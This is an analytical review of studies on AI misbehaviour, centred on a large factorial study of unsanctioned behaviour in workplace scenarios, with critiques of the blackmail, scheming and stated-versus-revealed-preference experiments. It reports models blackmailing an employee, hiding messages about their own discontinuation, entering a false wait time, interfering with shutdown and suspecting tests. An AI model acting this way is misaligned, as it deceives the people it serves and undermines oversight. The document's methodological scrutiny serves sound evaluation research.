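Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied the distinction to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked the models 23 questions about general principles, each in ten wordings, and then posed concrete choices that tested the same principles. If a model endorses a principle in all ten wordings but follows it in six of ten choices, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini.

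Some of these deviations aren't contradictions, because the general question and the matching choice differ. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, but in the matching choice, the model plays Peter and picks whom he likes. Another is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of its matching choices sacrifices two. The general questions and matching choices are also all text prompts without tools, so the study can't show how well a stated principle predicts an agent's actions.

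Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, matched the scenarios more closely. In one of the 248 scenarios, a hospital gets a bonus that pays for three people's jobs if its average emergency wait is under 30 minutes. The true average is 38 minutes. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that an employee called Dana should enter the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. It acted against its own judgement in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed screening, more often than in versions without the pressure. Three of the five instruction-tuned models tested showed no detectable gap.

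However, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving its judgement, but chose its action immediately, with a single letter. Letting it reason about the stakes before acting moved its choices back towards its judgement, so part of the gap is probably due to not deliberating. The "agent" also chose from a fixed menu and had no tools.

Reblitz-Richardson cites an earlier experiment, by Strakhov and Claude (2025), that did provide tools. Nine models faced each dilemma twice, once as a question and once as an agent with tools, and their two choices differed in 47.6% of 351 pairs. But the models answered each form of a dilemma only once. A model that picks one of two options 70% of the time in both forms would give different answers in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs by chance. Without repeated answers in each form, the 47.6% figure is weak evidence that the tools changed the models' choices.

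The funding email is a closer match for fraud. Singh and colleagues stopped some runs just before Kimi began to reason about the legal review and asked, "What would you do?" Kimi chose disclosure in 78% of these cases, compared with 65% when it acted. With 100 runs of each, the margin of error on this 13-point gap would be about 12 points. The answers were therefore a fair guide to the overall disclosure rate in this scenario, though they somewhat overstated it. Kimi also had the agent's full set of documents when it answered, which an ordinary vignette doesn't provide. Answers and actions can have similar disclosure rates for different reasons, so repeating the edits in both forms would show whether they have the same causes.

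## Twelve features varied across eleven workplace scenarios

The same edit can matter much more in one scenario than in another, as Singh and colleagues found with their funding emails. Finding out what generally makes agents misbehave therefore requires varying the same features in many scenarios. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute varied twelve features independently in eleven workplace scenarios and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. They registered their questions and main analyses in advance.

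They built on *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a study by Lynch, Wright and colleagues. In its best-known scenario, an agent learns from a company's email that an employee is having an affair, and some models blackmailed the employee with this information. The study varied whether the company planned to replace the agent and whether the company's aims conflicted with the agent's goal. Both the planned replacement and the conflict made misconduct more common.

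Researchers disagreed about what the blackmail study showed. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the *Propensity Inference* team, argues that the study clearly refutes the claim that current safety training stops models from acting egregiously against their developers' intentions. But models could act this way because they are playing a role, or because they reason that an agent needs to survive to reach its goals. The second explanation would be much more worrying, and the post argues that the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

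*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her trainers took it as a new compound word, but nobody had worked out how often such pairs would occur by chance. Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting the right ones without noticing.

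Summerfield and colleagues think much of the work on scheming has similar faults. It relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, doesn't define what would count as evidence, and describes models as if they had human intentions. They point out that a model given two contradictory instructions may waver between them whatever the story is about. This wavering alarms nobody when the instructions are about which dessert to recommend, but it looks like a will to survive when they are about the model shutting itself down.

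The complaint about missing controls applies less to the blackmail study, which compared versions with and without the threat and the conflict. The harder problem is that Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenario to bring out the behaviour. They listed these adjustments, which included closing off other ways for the agent to reach its goal.

### The scenarios and the factors

In each of the eleven scenarios, a model has a job such as email assistant, spam filter or security analyst, and has an opportunity to do something people would disapprove of. Most of these acts are undramatic, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the model, dismissing a security alert, or not sending a requested email. Järviniemi and colleagues call this unsanctioned behaviour and avoid the word "misaligned", since a model may also act this way out of confusion or with good intentions. GPT-5 judged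 each run against a description written for that scenario.

| Factor | Levels | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| *Strategic* | | |
| Goal instruction | 2 | Whether the prompt gives the model a goal |
| Goal conflict | 2 | Whether the humans' aims conflict with that goal |
| Threat | 3 | Whether the model faces replacement, something milder or nothing |
| Oversight | 2 | Whether somebody will review what the model does |
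| Efficacy | 2 | Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve its purpose |
| Reasoning privacy | 8 | Who can supposedly read the model's reasoning |
| *Non-strategic* | | |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | 5 | Whether the prompt encourages creativity or forbids unwanted acts |
| Independence instruction | 5 | Whether the model should act alone or consult people |
| Reasoning instruction | 6 | How the model should think about the task |
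| Filler | 2 | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task |
| Date | 8 | When the story takes place |
| Reasoning label | 8 | The tag that marks off the model's reasoning |

The division into strategic and non-strategic factors comes from instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with almost any goal have reason to stay in operation and gain resources. Strategic factors change how well an unsanctioned act would serve such an agent, while non-strategic factors do not. For example, an agent that wants to avoid replacement has more reason to hide a message when hiding it would work and nobody will check.

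Järviniemi and colleagues admit that the line is a judgement call. As Turner argues in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026), reality limits which plans are possible, but an AI's choice among them depends on how it makes decisions. We therefore can't determine what a strategic model would do from a list of incentives alone.

The goal instruction is the hardest feature to classify. It counts as strategic because it gives the model something to pursue, but it is also an instruction. One version is to support decisions that maximize business value and to be wary of harming the company's interests. A model that acts on this may just be following its prompt, like a model that consults people because it was instructed to. Summerfield and colleagues make the same objection to scheming research in general, and it still applies to the new design.

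Crossing all the levels gives 7,372,800 combinations per scenario, so Järviniemi and colleagues drew the levels at random and independently for each run. They weighted the draws towards goals and conflicts, which were present in 89% and 75% of runs, because unsanctioned behaviour was rare and they expected to see more of it under those conditions. They also couldn't fit every factor into every scenario. The spam filter scenario, for instance, had no goal conflict or threat.

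### From odds ratios to rates

For each run, the statistical model gives the probability of unsanctioned behaviour as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

This is a logistic regression. The intercept *b* describes how often a given model misbehaves in a given scenario, and each *c* is the contribution of one factor at its current level. The formula is simpler when written in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of unsanctioned behaviour are eᵇ × e^c₁ × … × e^c₁₂, so changing one factor multiplies the odds by a fixed number, the odds ratio.

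Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs without a goal conflict. The odds of misbehaviour are then 10 to 90, or 1/9. If a goal conflict has an odds ratio of 1.5, it raises the odds to 1/6. That means one run with misbehaviour for every six without, so the rate is 1 in 7, or 14.3%. If adding a goal instruction multiplies the odds by another 1.5, they become 1/4 and the rate rises to 20%.

An odds ratio of 1.5 corresponds to an increase from 1% to 1.5%, from 50% to 60%, or from 90% to 93%. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's summary of the work, describes this ratio as roughly a 1.5-fold increase in the rate, which is a good approximation only when the behaviour is rare.

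Odds ratios make it easier to compare scenarios with very different base rates, including those where a model almost always or almost never misbehaves. But the formula has no interaction terms, so it assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same number whatever the other factors are. This assumption is doubtful for the two goal factors, because a conflict with the model's assigned goal should matter less when the model has no assigned goal.

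### Why changes are more informative than rates

Suppose an older model interferes with its own shutdown in 50% of runs and a newer one in 20%. The newer model may care less about staying in operation, or it may be less inclined to interfere with anything people have set up. The rates fit both explanations, even though the two predict different behavior when a threat doesn't look like a shutdown.

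An experimenter can add a condition in which interfering would not keep the model running. Suppose the older model's interference rate then drops from 50% to 20%, which divides its odds of interfering by 4. If the newer model's rate drops from 20% to 6%, its odds also fall by a factor of about 4, so it is about as sensitive to its own survival as the older model and differs only in its general tendency to interfere. If the newer model's rate stays at 20%, its survival has no detectable effect on its choice.

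Järviniemi and colleagues use the same reasoning to answer a more general doubt. Researchers who search long enough may find a prompt that gets a model to do almost anything, including resist shutdown, so a high rate of resistance on that prompt is weak evidence of self-preservation. If removing the threat to the model changes the rate and other edits of similar size don't, self-preservation becomes a more plausible explanation.

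Absolute rates are still what matters to someone deciding whether to use a model, but the rates here describe only these scenarios, which the researchers had adjusted to produce misbehaviour.

### What happens when researchers tune a scenario

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of the scenarios. They had to revise some scenarios about a dozen times, or rewrite large parts of them, before it appeared. This creates a risk of circular analysis, which is using the same data to select what to test and then to test it (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*).

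Imagine that a threat of replacement has no effect whatsoever, and an experimenter who doesn't know this goes through the following steps:

1. The experimenter writes twelve drafts of a scenario, all with the threat, and runs each ten times.
2. The true rate of misbehaviour is 5% in every draft. By luck alone, there is still about a two-thirds chance that at least one draft shows misbehaviour in two or more of its ten runs.
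3. The experimenter keeps that draft and removes the threat.
4. In new runs the rate is back near 5%, and the threat seems to have caused the difference.

This is regression to the mean. An extreme result that is partly due to luck will usually be less extreme the next time. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend selecting on one set of data and testing on another, and that works here. If the experimenter had also rerun the chosen draft with the threat in place, its rate would have fallen to about 5% too.

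Fresh runs don't solve the problem when the drafts really differ. Suppose the threat has no effect, but accidents of wording give most drafts a rate of 2% and one draft a rate of 20%. A thousand new runs of that draft will still give about 20%. But removing the threat also changes the wording, which may disturb whatever raised that draft's rate. If the rate falls to 11%, halfway back to 2%, the threat will seem to have nearly doubled it. Removing a paragraph about the canteen might have done the same, because a scenario tuned until it produces a behaviour will tend to show less of it after almost any change.

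To avoid wording that happened to favour the version with a threat, Järviniemi and colleagues tuned each scenario on randomly drawn combinations of the factors. They looked for revisions that raised the average rate across versions with and without a threat, with and without a conflict, and so on. They also drew the models at random while tuning, so that the scenarios wouldn't suit one model better than the rest.

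The uneven draws leave some of the problem unsolved. A goal was present in 89% of runs, so the tuning mostly improved versions with a goal, and the rarer versions without one could show less misbehaviour for that reason alone. Järviniemi and colleagues mention this bias but think it is minor. The efficacy results give that view some support. The unsanctioned act would have worked in 85% of runs, nearly as uneven a split, yet efficacy had little effect. However, the efficacy edits were often short, so they may have disturbed the wording less.

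*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without this precaution. The researchers generated scenarios that gave an agent a long-term goal and a light hint to pursue it, and kept the 400 in which at least one model schemed. They then varied the goal, the hints, outside pressure and oversight. The models schemed in 74% to 81% of runs with the goal alone, compared with 22% to 32% with every factor off. Pressure alone added only 2 to 8 percentage points.

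Ruan and colleagues conclude that explicit goals are the strongest driver of scheming. But they selected the scenarios with a goal present, and never looked for ones in which models scheme under pressure without a goal. A gap of about 50 points is probably too large to come from selection alone, though the design can't show how much selection contributed. Some of the assigned goals, such as making sure the agent stays in use, are also close to instructions to scheme.

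The check of the automated judge has a related weakness. The judge's accuracy and precision were both 83%, and it missed no cases of scheming. This is only possible if it labelled every run in the sample as scheming, so the check provides no evidence that the judge can recognize a run without scheming.

### Which factors mattered

The largest effects in *Propensity Inference* came from two strategic factors, the goal instruction and the goal conflict, and two non-strategic ones, the instructions about misalignment and independence. The two goal factors multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5, depending on how capable the models were. As expected, telling a model not to do things people would disapprove of, or to consult people when unsure, fairly reliably reduced unsanctioned behaviour.

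Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted the equation separately to each of the 253 combinations of model and scenario. When a goal instruction or goal conflict had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats and reasoning privacy had less consistent effects. Oversight and efficacy had fewer clear effects than any of these, and the direction of those effects varied more.

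Among the incidental factors, more filler was associated with more unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, less in Meta's and about the same in Google's, so an average over all models would describe none of them well. Another incidental factor was the reasoning label. One label that is common in published alignment tests slightly changed the behaviour of the most capable group, which suggests that those models may have learned to associate it with tests.

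The number of runs makes these results look more precise than they are. The eleven scenarios come from only six basic stories, and the pooled analysis assumes that a factor has the same effect in all of them. Järviniemi and colleagues note that it would be better to let the effects vary between scenarios, but say this would need many more scenarios to give narrow estimates. Repeating the same few scenarios, like collecting a thousand answers to one vignette, gives little evidence about how the effects would differ in others.

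GPT-5 behaved in an unsanctioned way in 678 of its 7,557 runs, all 678 in a single scenario, where it should have flagged an incorrect automated decision while compiling a review. Across all models, that scenario and one about reviewing transcripts for cheating together account for 45% of the recorded cases. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that confusion may explain some of the cases in both. In the transcript scenario, many models hadn't read all the transcripts.

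### How the strategic share works

To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted the equation four times: with only the strategic factors (A), only the non-strategic ones (B), all twelve (C) and none (D). Each letter stands for the log-likelihood of that version, which is the logarithm of the probability it gives to what the models actually did. A higher number means a better fit. The strategic share is

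[(A − D) + (C − B)] / [2(C − D)]

The strategic factors improve the fit by A − D when added to an empty equation and by C − B when added after the non-strategic factors. The formula averages these two improvements and divides by C − D, the improvement from all twelve factors. For example, let D = −1,000, A = −940, B = −950 and C = −900. The strategic factors add 60 if they come first and 50 if they come last, an average of 55. All twelve add 100, so the strategic share is 55%. Averaging over both orders splits the credit for what the two groups explain in common equally between them.

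The share averaged slightly over half and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend with capability. The most capable group included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken.

Strategic factors account for roughly half of what the twelve factors explain together. UK AISI writes that they explained roughly half of all changes in behaviour, which is a broader claim than the formula supports. For a few model-scenario pairs, Järviniemi and colleagues estimated the most that any equation could explain from the settings alone. An equation that combined the twelve factors with details specific to each scenario captured about half of that maximum on average, and the twelve factors alone often captured much less.

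The share also depends on design choices unrelated to the models. UK AISI points out that other factors, or stronger wording for some of them, would have changed it. The probability of drawing each level also affects the share. For small effects, a two-level factor's contribution is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often one level occurs. A goal present in 89% of runs therefore contributes only about 40% of what it would if it were present in half of them. Counting the goal instruction as non-strategic would move the share in the opposite direction from including the goal in half of the runs. The finding that both groups of factors matter is solid, but I would be wary of reading anything into the figure of one half.

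### Conflict, or a request for confirmation

The goal conflict had an especially large effect on the Claude 4.5 models, and much of that effect came from one scenario. In it, a director asks the model to send an email opposing a large order of computer chips that a colleague will place the next morning. Not sending the email counts as unsanctioned. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often didn't when there was one.

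Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models had often asked the director for confirmation instead. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the email could cost the company tens of millions of dollars, and repeatedly cited its instruction to be wary of harming the company's interests. It then listed its concerns to the director and asked whether to go ahead. A careful human assistant might do the same, and Järviniemi and colleagues accept that the conflict may simply have given the models a better reason to check.

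They also repeated the analysis without this scenario and three others in which the unsanctioned act could be interpreted more charitably. One involves passing evidence of corporate espionage to someone who claims to work for the US Department of Justice, which some people would call whistleblowing. Most effects stayed about the same. But in the more capable half of the models, the effects of the goal instruction and the goal conflict shrank greatly, and the strategic share fell. The apparent trend for more capable models to be more sensitive to goal conflict therefore depends largely on cases that may not be misconduct.

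Given this, UK AISI seems to go too far in concluding that the results support reading earlier incidents as partly genuine misalignment. The paper's claims are more cautious, and it offers no direct evidence on whether the models' motives were misaligned.

### Suspicion of a test

The factors affected evaluation awareness as well as behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues used GPT-5 to search the models' reasoning for unprompted remarks about being in a test. Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning showed at least some suspicion in 30% of the runs they checked, ranging from 2% to 69% across scenarios. In the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflicts and threats raised the odds of such remarks, at most doubling them. Oversight and efficacy had effects of similar size on these odds, although they hardly changed the models' behaviour.

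A difference in behaviour between two levels may therefore come partly from a difference in suspicion. The scoring alone can produce such a difference. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized a security alert about its own misconduct as part of a test and declined to take part. It never passed the alert to a human, so the run counted as unsanctioned. If a threat makes a model more suspicious, and suspicion makes it refuse to take part, the threat will seem to have made it cover up its misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating how suspicion affected behaviour, but their data gave no strong evidence either way.

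### Prominent factors and subtle ones

The weak effect of efficacy could be reassuring. A model that misbehaves to achieve something should do so less when it can't succeed, so Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that the models respond more to the prominent parts of a story than to consequences. Efficacy should also affect a model with a goal more than one without, but an exploratory test found no significant interaction of this kind.

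However, some factors were easier to notice than others. Several long messages discussed the goal conflict, and whole documents described the plan to decommission the model. Efficacy often depended on a small detail. In one scenario, the user's calendar showed a meeting later that day with the recipient of an email, so the recipient would get the information even if the email was never sent. A model had to find the calendar entry and infer this from it before efficacy could influence its choice.

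The comparison between goal conflict and efficacy is therefore also a comparison between a manipulation several paragraphs long and one of a single line. Järviniemi and colleagues could have checked the efficacy manipulation by asking the models, in copies of the finished runs, whether the unsanctioned act would have worked. They did not measure this systematically, so the weak effect of efficacy could mean that the models gave the outcome little weight or that they never worked out what it would be.
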